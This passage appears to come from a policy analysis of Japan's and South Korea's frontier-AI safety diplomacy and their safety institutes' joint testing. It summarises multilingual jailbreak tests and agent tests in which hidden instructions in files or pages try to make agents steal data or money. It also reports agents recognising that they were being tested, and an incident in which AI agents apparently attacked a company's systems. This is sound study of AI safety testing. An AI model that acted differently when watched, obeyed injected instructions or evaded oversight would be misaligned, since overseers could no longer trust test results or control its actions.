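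Japan also took more initiative than South Korea. It was involved in the summit's safety theme for months and recruited an Indian company to the Hiroshima process, whereas South Korea's main role came from its turn as GPAI co-chair. But Japan did less work related to frontier risk than it had in Paris, where GPAI's Tokyo centre helped run a meeting on the safety of AGI and the control of autonomous systems. In New Delhi, the centre's official side event, organised with the Paris and Montreal centres and an Indian educational partner, was called "Empowering Youth in AI Global Governance" and featured students' research on AI, work and society. The centre also helped with an innovation workshop for students. Both events were worthwhile, but they had little to do with severe harms.

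In Paris, South Korea's privacy commission and four other authorities issued a statement on AI and personal data, a subject the main declaration neglected. The commission kept looking for support afterwards, and another fifteen jurisdictions signed at a conference in Seoul that September, according to MLex's *Global AI data protection framework grows signatory numbers to 20* (2025). South Korea could have used the same method in New Delhi to issue a short statement on testing frontier models with Canada, Singapore and a few others, but Bae is not reported to have proposed one.

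## What did the two safety institutes do around the summits?

In early February 2025, a few days before the Paris summit, South Korea's science minister, Yoo Sang-im, announced that his country would use the summit to propose taking over leadership of the network of AI safety institutes from the United States. The network had ten members and was less than three months old. Choonsik Yoo (2025), in *South Korea seeks to lead global AI safety institute network, minister says*, reported the plan for MLex, a regulatory news service, and described it as part of a wider effort to play a larger role in global debates on AI governance.

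The bid failed. No published account of the Paris summit confirms that the minister made the proposal there, and no other member is known to have publicly supported or opposed it. Ten days after the summit, Kim Myuhng-joo, the director of South Korea's institute, was mainly trying to reassure people that the network would survive. He expected a few more months of uncertainty but thought the network was less endangered than it looked, according to Choonsik Yoo's *AI safety institute network not endangered, despite uncertainty, South Korean official says* (2025). By July, members expected Britain to take over from the United States after November, Kim said in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025). Britain became "Network Coordinator" that December and still holds the role. South Korea did host the network's 2026 meeting, in Seoul alongside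 a machine learning conference.

South Korea's bid to lead the network is still the best evidence that a minister from either country cared about it. Leading it would have taken staff time, and a government that wanted to drop the subject would be unlikely to volunteer. But the motive may have been mostly prestige, as with Bae Kyung-hoon's later talk of leading global AI governance.

### The language tests presented in Paris

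The network had published three joint testing exercises by October 2026. American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a November 2024 pilot on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The pilot report acknowledges "input" from other members without naming them, so any part that Japan or South Korea played is undocumented. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion in its comparison of each institute's role.

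Japan had a leading role in the second exercise, which the network presented at the Paris summit. Its larger part tested whether safeguards that hold in English also hold in other languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe how it worked:

1. The institutes chose 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules.
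2. They translated the prompts into nine other languages, including Japanese and Korean, though some languages got only part of the set.
3. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.
4. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and speakers of each language then checked its judgements.

Japan co-led this part with Singapore. Its institute also ran the Japanese tests separately to see whether a different computing setup changed the results. South Korea's institute reviewed the Korean answers and wrote the analysis.

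On average, the reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but the results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. The models were weakest on jailbreaking prompts, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these.

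The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers most often in Japanese, on 18.9 per cent of answers, compared with 6.7 per cent in Korean. Its most common error was to accept answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it would do for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the details encouraged the user to go ahead.

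These results are somewhat relevant to severe harms, since a user who is refused in English can ask again in Korean. An unreliable judge would also make the results of a test for dangerous capabilities in Japanese unreliable. But none of the five categories covered chemical or biological weapons, or loss of human control. The results are also rough, since they come from a single run for each language and few reviewers.

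### The cyber tests

The smaller part of the second exercise came closer to frontier safety. Britain led it and tested Mistral Large on two sets of hacking tasks. One was Cybench, 40 tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in a computer system. The other was 13,000 prompts supplied by France. The British institute ran each task ten times.

Japan and South Korea translated cyber tasks into their own languages to see whether the model's hacking ability depended on the language of the instructions, and Japan compared the Japanese and English results. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary for the Paris summit, has lessons on method but no success rates for these tasks. In it, the network's members also warn against treating either part of the exercise as a sign of whether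 a model is fit for release.

In the version of this summary on the Singapore institute's website, dated 10 February, the members write that such cooperation matters for public safety and national security fields "such as cybersecurity, chemical and biological capabilities, and software R&D". The version on the Japanese institute's website, dated 11 and 12 February, mentions only cybersecurity. The difference may have been ordinary editing, since neither part of the exercise tested chemical or biological capabilities. Still, the broader version shows that the members saw a link between these modest tests and the risks that ministers had named in Seoul.

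### The tests of AI agents

The third exercise, on AI agents, came out in July 2025 to accompany the network's meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The United States did not take part. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led another round of cyber tests. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third leader, but the full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists only Singapore and Britain.

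In the tests on fraud and leaks, two models each attempted 156 tasks in nine languages, including Japanese and Korean. They used simulated tools, such as an email program or a payment service. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the models were supposed to refuse them. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. Still others were innocent requests that could easily go wrong, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

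One model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. These low pass rates overstate the danger, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task and, on some tasks, if it couldn't use the tools. The automated judges did worse than in the language tests. Their verdicts differed from people's on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

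Japan's institute did less than in the second exercise. It translated the tasks, reviewed the Japanese results and helped check Singapore's English reviews, but there is no record that it ran a model. South Korea's institute did more. It ran experiments of its own on whether an agent's safety depends on two things:

- *Temperature*, a setting that makes a model's output more or less random. The institute tried eleven settings, with five runs of each, and found no significant difference.
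- *Size*. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones. The exception was one pair of models on the fraud tasks, and the institute suspected that the automated judges had mislabelled some of the failures.

In English, the agents appeared to notice in at least seven cases that they were in a simulation. This accidental finding is the one most relevant to loss of control, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside it, making the test falsely reassuring. One agent followed an instruction to invent a person and apply for an American social security number, then added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Seah and colleagues attribute much of the agents' apparent awareness to unrealistic tools. That is probably right for models of this kind, but test recognition will be a serious problem for anyone who tests more capable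 ones.

The British, Australian and EU institutes ran the cyber tests on two further models, using Cybench and 79 easier tasks. South Korea's institute helped to analyse the records, as did Kenya's and Canada's. Both models did far worse on Cybench than on the easier tasks. One of them used up its whole text allowance on about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts. Testers who give a model too small an allowance will underestimate how dangerous it is, but doubling the allowance hardly improved this model's success rate, so the limit was not why it failed.

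South Korea also ran a test with Singapore alone and published the results in January 2026, a month before the New Delhi summit. The two institutes tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks*, 2026). The twelve tasks involved no attackers or malicious users. Each institute built its own testing system, so South Korea no longer depended on Singapore to run the models.

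### How much of this was frontier safety?

The table sorts the tests by subject. "None recorded" means that the published reports mention no role, which doesn't prove that there was none.

| Test | Subject | Japan's institute | South Korea's institute | Severe risk tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages, February 2025 | Crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking | Co-led; ran the Japanese tests | Reviewed the Korean answers | Indirectly, through jailbreaking |
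| Cyber, February 2025 | Hacking tasks | Translated tasks; compared Japanese and English | Translated tasks | Yes |
| Agents, July 2025 | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Translated tasks and reviewed results | Ran its own experiments | No |
| Agents and cyber, July 2025 | Hacking tasks | None recorded | Analysed test records | Yes |
| With Singapore, January 2026 | Accidental data leaks | None | Built and ran its own tests | No |

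Only the two cyber tests measured a capability that could lead to severe harm, and Britain led both. Japan and South Korea put most of their effort into languages, privacy and the everyday reliability of agents. These subjects make sense for them, because few other governments can check a model's Korean, and a Japanese company about to connect an agent to its customer records needs to know whether the agent will leak them. But this is ordinary safety work, and by the standard set in Seoul it's not much from two institutes whose governments had endorsed a text on biological weapons and AI escaping human oversight.

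Institutes have good reasons not to publish tests on biological weapons, so each may have done work that outsiders can't see. The joint exercises also aimed mainly to improve testing methods, and a team that has learned to give an agent enough room to work, or to catch a judge's mistakes in Japanese, can use those skills in a more dangerous field. This counts in both countries' favour, but it doesn't show that either institute has run tests in such a field.

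Japan's institute went from co-leading an exercise and running models to translating and reviewing, while South Korea's began as a reviewer and ended with its own testing system. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give an institute the power to carry one out, and that this power depends on who runs the models and decides what to test. By that measure, South Korea gained more from the network than Japan did, although it never led an exercise.

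### A network without "safety" in its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members said in their *Mission Statement* (2024) that they wanted to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" and to build on the annex that leaders had endorsed in Seoul.

Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their institutes in 2025. At the network's meeting in Vancouver that July, members discussed doing the same, but some objected and the proposal failed. Kim didn't name the objectors in the published part of his interview, so it is unclear where Japan and South Korea stood. After a meeting in San Diego in December, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025)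 reported the change.

The stated purpose changed too. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), members now want to build a shared understanding of how to measure "the capabilities of advanced AI". This includes dangerous capabilities, but also skills such as translation or bookkeeping. The UK government justifies the work by the need for public trust, which it calls vital to adoption, and the Paris and New Delhi declarations contain much the same argument.

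In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency, describes its aims in the network as promoting innovation, reflecting "American values" and countering authoritarian influence. It mentions the security of AI systems but does not list safety as an aim. Japan and South Korea therefore belong to a group whose most powerful member no longer presents it as a safety project. Staying was still better for them than leaving, because a network without the United States would have less influence over the country where most frontier developers are based.

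The network's work changed less than its name. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists best practice for testing agents as the network's next task after its Seoul meeting. For the same meeting, Canada's institute wrote about which results evaluators should keep secret, with chemical, biological and nuclear test data as examples. Singapore and France contributed papers on other open questions. The British account of the meeting lists no such paper from Japan or South Korea, the host country.

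### What did the network do at the two summits?

According to Kim, the network held all its planned events in Paris. He had announced in January that the language test results would probably come out there (Choonsik Yoo, *Google, Mistral AI models tested for language, cultural risks*, 2025). So the institutes brought safety work, with Japan as one of the three lead authors, to a summit that had turned to other subjects.

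On 10 February, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told a summit panel about a "Joint Testing Report with Japan", which she presented as a way of making models safer in languages other than English. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from her ministry, MDDI, gives the details. No Japanese or South Korean politician is reported to have mentioned the joint tests in Paris, where South Korea's minister spoke the same day about electricity and chips.

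In February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, the network's members published eight points of agreement about evaluations instead of preparing a test. For example, they agreed that evaluators should state their objectives and describe their methods so that others can repeat them. The members planned to meet at the summit to compare lessons and set priorities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

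The questions the members left open are more relevant to frontier safety than the points they agreed on. One is whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", a theory of how what it measures could lead to real-world harm. Without one, testers can't tell what a high chemistry score implies about that harm. To find out whether a model could help a terrorist, for example, a tester has to work out which steps the terrorist would find hardest and then test the model on those. Some evaluators already do this, but the members and the companies they met in San Diego had not settled whether it should be standard practice.

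Neither Takaichi nor Bae mentioned the institutes or the network in their speeches in New Delhi. Bae had particular reason to, since South Korea's institute had published its test with Singapore a month earlier, and he co-chaired the GPAI council with Teo, the minister who had promoted the network's previous work in Paris.

### The International AI Safety Reports

The International AI Safety Reports deal with severe risks much more directly than the joint tests do. Yoshua Bengio led a large group of researchers who reviewed the evidence on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other dangers, and published one report before each summit, in January 2025 and February 2026. Japan and South Korea made only a small contribution, as two of about thirty governments that nominated experts to an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers decided on the content.

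A seat on such a panel takes a government very little effort, but it does mean that neither government could claim to be unaware of the risks. Bae didn't mention the second report in his speech to the plenary in New Delhi.

### Does technical work count without ministers behind it?

Technical work arguably can't keep an issue on the agenda without political backing. Ministers decide what governments negotiate and fund, and few of them read reports on how to test AI agents in nine languages. The network's history partly supports this view, since its members dropped the word "safety" within five months of refusing to do so. No text from Paris or New Delhi would prevent Japan or South Korea from closing its institute.

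The objection is weaker than it seems, because governments can't hire and train a testing team in the week that a dangerous model appears. South Korea's institute took about a year to go from reviewing answers to running tests on a system of its own. Japan's institute had already worked on hacking tests when Takaichi and Modi recognised in July 2026 that frontier models have advanced cyber capabilities. The institutes give ministers someone to ask when they start to worry about such a model, and keep that expertise available even in years when no minister is interested.

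The backing would also have taken little effort. Teo gave it in Paris as one of three announcements, although the declarations didn't mention the institutes. This reflects worse on Japan than on South Korea, because Japan co-led the tests but left a Singaporean minister to announce them. South Korea had a smaller part in the work but at least had a minister who wanted to lead the network.

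## Did the two governments raise frontier risk in other forums?

Both governments raised frontier risk elsewhere, in stronger terms than in Paris or New Delhi. In September 2025 President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea warned the UN Security Council about AI escaping human control. Takaichi named the same danger at an online meeting in the autumn of 2026, after Japan had signed statements with France and India that deal with risks from advanced models. So both governments had a view on frontier risk, despite their silence at the summits. But they mostly described the risks without proposing limits, and much of what they signed in the same period is about adoption, research and industry.

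### Lee at the Security Council

South Korea held the presidency of the Security Council in September 2025 and made a debate on AI the main event of its month. It had much more choice over this debate than over a speaking slot at another country's summit. In a concept note sent to the members (Cha, 2025, *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative*), South Korea warned that people could misuse AI to "conduct cyberattacks or design new types of weapons of mass destruction" and asked which risks of misuse were most urgent.

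South Korea listed Yoshua Bengio as an expert speaker. According to the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), an automatic transcript, he told the Council that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to develop. He also said that nobody knows how to control the most advanced systems reliably, and called for international red lines and for technology to verify agreements. The other expert, Yejin Choi of Stanford University, spoke about smaller models and wider access.

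Lee chaired the UN Security Council's open debate on 24 September and also spoke at it. He repeated the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of AI to a tiger cub that may grow up to devour us. He said that if AI "were to escape human control", the world could not avoid a dystopia of disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks. He also said that if AI ever led to humanity's downfall, the cause would probably be a failure to agree on common global norms. The Asia Business Daily's translation, *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, has "extinction" instead of "downfall".

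President Lee spoke about loss of control before the Security Council, which clearly passes the test for speeches. Neither Yoo in Paris nor Bae in New Delhi said anything nearly as strong. But most of the disasters Lee listed are things people do with AI, so he may have been thinking more of misuse than of a system that evades its operators. He also didn't propose a norm, such as a threshold or a duty to test models before release. He recalled the Seoul summit's three themes but left out the ministers' passages on severe risks.

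### What South Korea signed afterwards

Lee told the Council that South Korea was working on an AI initiative for APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States, China and Japan. South Korea chaired APEC that year, and APEC leaders adopted the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)* in Gyeongju about five weeks after the debate. The initiative is about economic growth, skills and investment in infrastructure, and does not contain the words "safety" or "risk".

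APEC texts need the agreement of every member, so South Korea, as chair, could hardly have added a passage on risk thresholds against American wishes. But it could choose the tasks of the Asia-Pacific AI Center, which it promised in the same text to fund and operate by itself. The centre's stated tasks are training, innovation and information exchange. South Korea could have added frontier safety work if it had wanted to fund that in the region.

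President Macron visited Tokyo and then Seoul in the same week in April 2026, which allows a fairly direct comparison. In Seoul, France and South Korea signed a letter of intent on AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. Lee expected it to lay the ground for "new growth drivers in future industries", according to Daum's *Lee, Macron pledge joint response to Mideast energy shock, Hormuz security*. Lokmat Times' *S. Korea, France vow closer cooperation in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported that Bae and his French counterpart discussed research cooperation in AI and other strategic sciences. The letter may contain more than Lee mentioned, but he presented it as industrial policy.

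South Korea's statement with the European Union in June went a little further. One of the 36 paragraphs in the *Joint Statement following the 11th European Union* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), begins with AI uptake, innovation and competitiveness. The leaders then recognise the importance of AI safety and "security concerns regarding malicious use of AI", and agree to conclude a cooperation arrangement on AI. "Malicious use" could equally mean a biological weapon or a deepfake. Japan has agreed to conclude a similar arrangement with the EU, and PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* lists AI safety among its subjects.

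South Korea was also a guest at the G7 digital ministers' meeting in Paris on 29 May. Its delegate, Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myeong, argued that countries should advance innovation and trust together rather than choose between them. DigitalToday reported that he mentioned the AI Seoul Summit and his country's safety institute, which Bae had left out of his speech in New Delhi. The institute was one of many topics he covered, along with vouchers for small firms that adopt AI, low-power data centres and the sexual exploitation of children online. The report includes no remark from him on what the institute tests for.

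Japan, a G7 member, attended the meeting of G7 digital and technology ministers. The ministers' priorities were secure AI, openness, the resilience of the digital sector and the safety of minors online, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI, resilience*.

### Japan's statement with France

Takaichi and Macron issued the *Japan-France Joint Statement on Cooperation in the field of AI* (2026) in Tokyo on 1 April, six weeks after the New Delhi summit. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the statement's three pillars as "AI safety, AI for security, and AI for Good".

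Under the first pillar, the leaders stressed the need for closer cooperation on security and safety risks, such as information manipulation and cybersecurity, from AI models and systems with a high systemic impact. The wording resembles the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which covers the most capable models, so France may have supplied it. The leaders also wanted the two countries' safety institutes to do more joint research on safety, security and evaluation.

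This is more specific than Takaichi's message to New Delhi, which mentioned neither the institutes nor any difference between advanced models and other AI. It is less specific than the ministers' statement in Seoul. The leaders did not mention biological weapons or loss of control over general-purpose models, though they separately discussed military AI and affirmed that it needs to be human-centred. Under the third pillar, they reaffirmed their commitment to develop AI in line with the Paris statement, so they evidently saw no conflict between that statement and closer work on safety.

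One can't infer much from the order of the pillars. Shortly before the visit, Seo (2026) relayed a report in the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei that the cooperation concerned dual-use (civilian and military) technology and aimed to reduce dependence on China. The foreign ministry's one-page summary of the statement includes a general sentence on the risks of AI models but omits the reference to high systemic impact and the joint research by the institutes.

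The first meeting under the statement is better evidence of what Japan and France wanted from it. Akahori Takeshi of Japan's foreign ministry and David Bertolotti of France's chaired the meeting in Paris on 19 June. The Japanese ministry's *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026) lists three topics: stronger national AI capabilities, cooperation with the Global South, and the use of AI in dual-use and security sectors. These match the second and third pillars. On the first pillar, the ministry records only a discussion of "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" in the Global South.

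Six Japanese ministries and agencies took part, including the defence ministry, and companies such as SoftBank and Sakana AI joined a second session. Japan's safety institute is not listed as a participant. The safety institutes may be cooperating through other channels, and one meeting is too little to show how the dialogue will develop. So far, though, the safety pillar has produced the least visible work.

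### Claude Mythos and the statement with India

Japan's language on frontier models changed after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of users. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working code to exploit them. On 12 May Takaichi ordered her government to prepare cybersecurity measures as soon as possible, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026). Six days later the government had a package that included stronger defences for 15 key infrastructure sectors, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Raises Concerns over Advanced AI, Urges Measures* (2026).

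The cabinet then approved a revised AI Basic Plan on 14 July. Asia Today (2026), a South Korean newspaper citing Japan's Mainichi Shimbun, reported that the plan treats the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks as a main risk. The newspaper described a growing view that Japan could no longer rely on companies' voluntary measures for such models. However, the measures it listed are mostly defensive and would not prevent a developer from releasing a dangerous model. Under these measures, infrastructure operators should protect themselves better, software suppliers should find flaws earlier, and Japan should use advanced AI to detect attacks.

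The statement that Takaichi and Modi issued in July 2026 fits this pattern. They recognised the cyber capabilities of frontier models and, in the text from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, wrote that arrangements for "evaluation, controlled release and trusted access" should be based on risk. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a similar provision on release. The provision brings back part of the thinking behind the Seoul thresholds, since a developer would have to assess how dangerous a model is before deciding who may use it.

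In the same sentence, the leaders asked for attention to "the legitimate cyber-defense needs of responsible partners". Japan and India presumably count themselves among those partners. If only a few American companies can use a model that finds flaws in banking software, a bank in Tokyo or Mumbai is at a disadvantage. So the leaders were asking developers both to be careful and to give their countries access. Both requests are reasonable, but Japan would have asked for access even if it had no interest in limiting frontier models.

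Most of the statement is about other matters. The leaders welcomed the outcomes of the New Delhi summit, encouraged institutions to work together through the Trusted AI Commons, and planned cooperation on data centres, chips and language models. They reaffirmed a goal of bringing 500 Indian AI specialists to Japan by 2030. They did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Still, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs named "responses to frontier AI" as one of the statement's subjects in its account of the meeting. It had not named this subject in its summaries of the Paris and New Delhi texts.

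### The Friends Group's Action Plan

Japan had the most freedom to choose the subject when it hosted the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, less than a month after the New Delhi summit. The meeting had 190 participants from 35 countries and regions. *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026) lists several Japanese ministers and vice-ministers among them.

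The resulting *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026* has two halves, one on governance and one on the "social deployment" of AI. The governance half consists of seminars, workshops on the OECD's AI principles and the Hiroshima reporting framework, and a study of how different countries' rules fit together. The deployment half covers courses, programmes for young people, and the exchange of successful uses of AI.

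An annex describes what 20 governments, companies and other organisations will contribute. Only one entry, from the non-profit SaferAI, is directly about severe risks. SaferAI planned a workshop on "risk modeling for large-scale risks to society from frontier AI", a topic close to a question that the institutes' network had left open the month before. Two other entries are somewhat relevant. Anthropic reports through the Hiroshima framework on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, and Singapore offered a session on the risks of AI agents.

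Japan's communications ministry leads or co-leads several of the plan's projects, but none is about severe risks. At the meeting, the OECD also announced a pilot version of a revised reporting framework. Adding a direct question about weapons or loss of control to the new version would probably do more for frontier safety than the workshops, because the OECD publishes companies' reports.

### After the incidents of July to September 2026

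On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI later found that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack during a test. OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training in August and a broader pause in September. The attack was much closer to what the ministers in Seoul had called evading human oversight than anything governments could have cited in Paris or New Delhi.

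Japan's revised AI Basic Plan came two days before the disclosure, so it was a response to Mythos, not to this attack. APEC's *Statement on Promoting AI Development in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2026), issued by its members on 24 July at a forum in Chengdu, China, encouraged "secure development and deployment", wider adoption and support for open-source models, but did not mention agents or loss of control. This omission is weak evidence about Japan and South Korea, because eight days is a short time to change a text that all members must accept.

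Takaichi spoke more plainly that autumn, at a meeting on AI security that the French government organised. The participants included political leaders and AI companies, and some of them, including Takaichi, joined online. According to UA.News' *Japan's Takaichi calls for international AI cooperation*, which relays The Japan Times, she named cyberattacks and the loss of control over advanced AI as new security challenges. No Japanese leader is on record as mentioning loss of control at the Seoul, Paris or New Delhi summits. Elbalad News, an Arabic-language site, reported that Takaichi also promised closer cooperation with other countries on risk assessment and information exchange.

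Yet Japan did not sign the meeting's outcome document. Kihara Minoru, the chief cabinet secretary, said that governments should not prejudge any particular approach at this stage. The refusal is hard to judge because it is unclear what the document would have committed Japan to. Japan may have turned down firm rules for frontier models, the kind of step that the Seoul ministers had planned, or it may have declined one country's style of regulation, which a government could do while still taking the danger seriously. Kihara also said that Tokyo had learned of the schedule only late in the previous week, which left little time to study a text.

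Whether South Korea took part in that meeting, or took any position on the incidents of the summer, is also unclear.

### Did they choose other venues on purpose?

Governments often raise a subject where they think they can achieve the most, so officials who were silent at one summit could have been pursuing the matter elsewhere. The dates help to check this.

| Occasion | Country | Severe risks mentioned | Main subject |
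|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council debate, September 2025 | South Korea | New weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI escaping control | Peace and security |
| APEC initiative, autumn 2025 | Both | None | Growth and adoption |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Both | None, beyond Takaichi's remark on information security | Adoption and inclusion |
| Friends Group plan, March 2026 | Japan | One workshop by a non-profit | Governance and adoption |
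| Statement with France, April 2026 | Japan | Risks from models with a high systemic impact | Safety, industry and security |
| Statement with the EU, June 2026 | South Korea | Malicious use, in general terms | Trade, security and many others |
| Statement with India, July 2026 | Japan | Misuse of frontier models' cyber capabilities | Research, industry and adoption |
| French meeting, autumn 2026 | Japan | Cyberattacks and loss of control | AI security |

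South Korea gave its strongest warning at the UN Security Council, five months before New Delhi. The Council deals with threats to peace, so it was a natural place for the warning, and Bae may have thought that a summit on "impact" was not. But a government that moves an issue to a better forum normally tries to get something done there. Lee asked for common norms in general terms, and the texts South Korea later negotiated contain little or nothing about severe risks. He seems to have meant the warning but not made it a priority for his diplomats.

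Japan's clearest statements, by contrast, came after New Delhi and mostly after Mythos, so they don't show that it was raising the subject elsewhere while it kept quiet in February. The Friends Group is the best evidence that Japan wasn't deliberately saving the subject for other forums. Japan founded the group, hosted the meeting and helped to shape the plan, but severe risks had hardly any place in it. A simpler explanation is that the Japanese government started to worry about frontier models when one of them threatened its banks and power companies. The statement with France doesn't fit this explanation neatly, since it came six days before the release of Mythos, but its examples were also cyberattacks and manipulated information.

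### Japan's plan to host a summit

At a meeting on 19 December 2025, Takaichi told her ministries to work towards holding an AI summit in Japan as early as possible. Jiji Press's *Takaichi Aims at Holding AI Summit in Japan* (2025) reported that officials and researchers from around the world would discuss issues such as the risks of AI at the summit. At the December meeting she also said that AI "will dictate our national power" and called for a "counteroffensive" in the field, with more than 1 trillion yen of public investment.

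The leaders of the last two host countries have since supported her intention, Macron in April 2026 and Modi in July. In June, French and Japanese officials discussed cooperation towards the summit. None of them gave a date for it. Switzerland's president, Guy Parmelin, announced in New Delhi that Geneva will host the next summit in 2027 (Digital Watch, *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will co-chair that summit and host the one in 2028 (Sharjah 24, *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit*, 2026). If the summits stay annual, Japan could not host one until 2029 unless it shared the hosting with another country or held an extra meeting.

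Japan has not announced a theme for the summit it plans to host. The December remark about risks is the best sign that frontier safety might be on the agenda, but in the autumn Takaichi connected the plan with her updated vision of a "free and open Indo-Pacific", a broad foreign policy programme. As host, Japan would write the first draft of the declaration and decide whether to include a passage on severe risks, so it could no longer attribute a weak text to another host.

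## Why did both governments accept declarations that said little about frontier risk?

The best explanation is that both governments put growth first in their own AI policies and neither declaration required them to give anything up. American influence explains less than it seems to, because both governments signed the Paris statement even though the United States refused to sign it. Ties with India help explain Japan's conduct in New Delhi, and South Korea's political crisis explains very little.

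Much of this section is inference, because neither government is known to have explained publicly why it accepted declarations that left out the passages on severe risks it had endorsed in Seoul. Laws, agreements and officials' remarks show what the two governments wanted from AI, but not whether those aims led them to sign.

A good explanation should also account for the delegates' silence on frontier risk, since a government can sign a weak declaration and still press the issue in a speech. The table shows what we would expect under each explanation.

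| Explanation | Expected in Paris | Expected in New Delhi |
|---|---|---|
| Growth comes first at home | Both sign; delegates talk about industry | Both sign; delegates talk about industry |
| The two governments follow Washington | Neither signs | Both sign and avoid talk of global rules |
| They want good relations with India and the Global South | Both sign and join projects that India backs | Both sign, praise the host and avoid awkward subjects |
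| Non-binding texts cost nothing to sign | Both sign, as does nearly everyone else | Both sign, as does nearly everyone else |
| Politics at home took up leaders' attention | South Korea does less than Japan | With new leaders in office, both do more |

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's cabinet submitted an AI bill to parliament on 28 February 2025, 17 days after the Paris summit, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025). Parliament approved it in May, and most of it took effect on 4 June, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*.

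The purpose of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025, English text from Japanese Law Translation) is to promote the development and use of AI, and one of its basic principles is to make Japan's AI industries more competitive. Another principle covers risks, such as crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The government has to issue guidelines that follow international norms, study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and advise companies. Companies "must cooperate" with government measures but face no penalty if they don't. No provision applies specifically to the most capable models.

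The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* says that Japan aims to be "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI". A government with that aim would have had no difficulty accepting either declaration.

Japan had considered a stricter law before the Seoul summit. In February 2024 a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required companies to notify the government about advanced AI systems and report on them, according to Ichikawa (2025) in *Norms in New Technological Domains*. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that the government favoured strong regulation at the time. The bill did not include those duties a year later.

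Ichikawa, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, argues that the party's motive in 2024 was to keep others from criticising Japan for inadequate laws if advanced AI caused problems somewhere in the world, and not necessarily to reduce risks in Japan. If that is right, Japan was following the international mood when it considered duties for developers, as the EU and the United States were doing, and when it dropped the idea as the mood changed. This would also explain how Japan could endorse the Seoul statement and then, nine months later, the Paris one. A constant preference for growth explains that less well, because Japan already had that preference before Seoul.

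Ichikawa also offers a cultural explanation, that the Japanese public fears AGI less than Western publics do, partly because of religion and friendly robots in popular culture. The claim about religion is speculative. As evidence of low interest in governance, Ichikawa counts 2.5 per cent of the sentences in Japan's 2022 AI strategy as addressing it, compared with 24 per cent in Britain's 2021 strategy. But this exaggerates the difference, because Japan had published its AI ethics guidelines separately. Still, if Japanese voters don't worry about AGI, their ministers have little reason to mention it abroad.

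### South Korea's AI Basic Act

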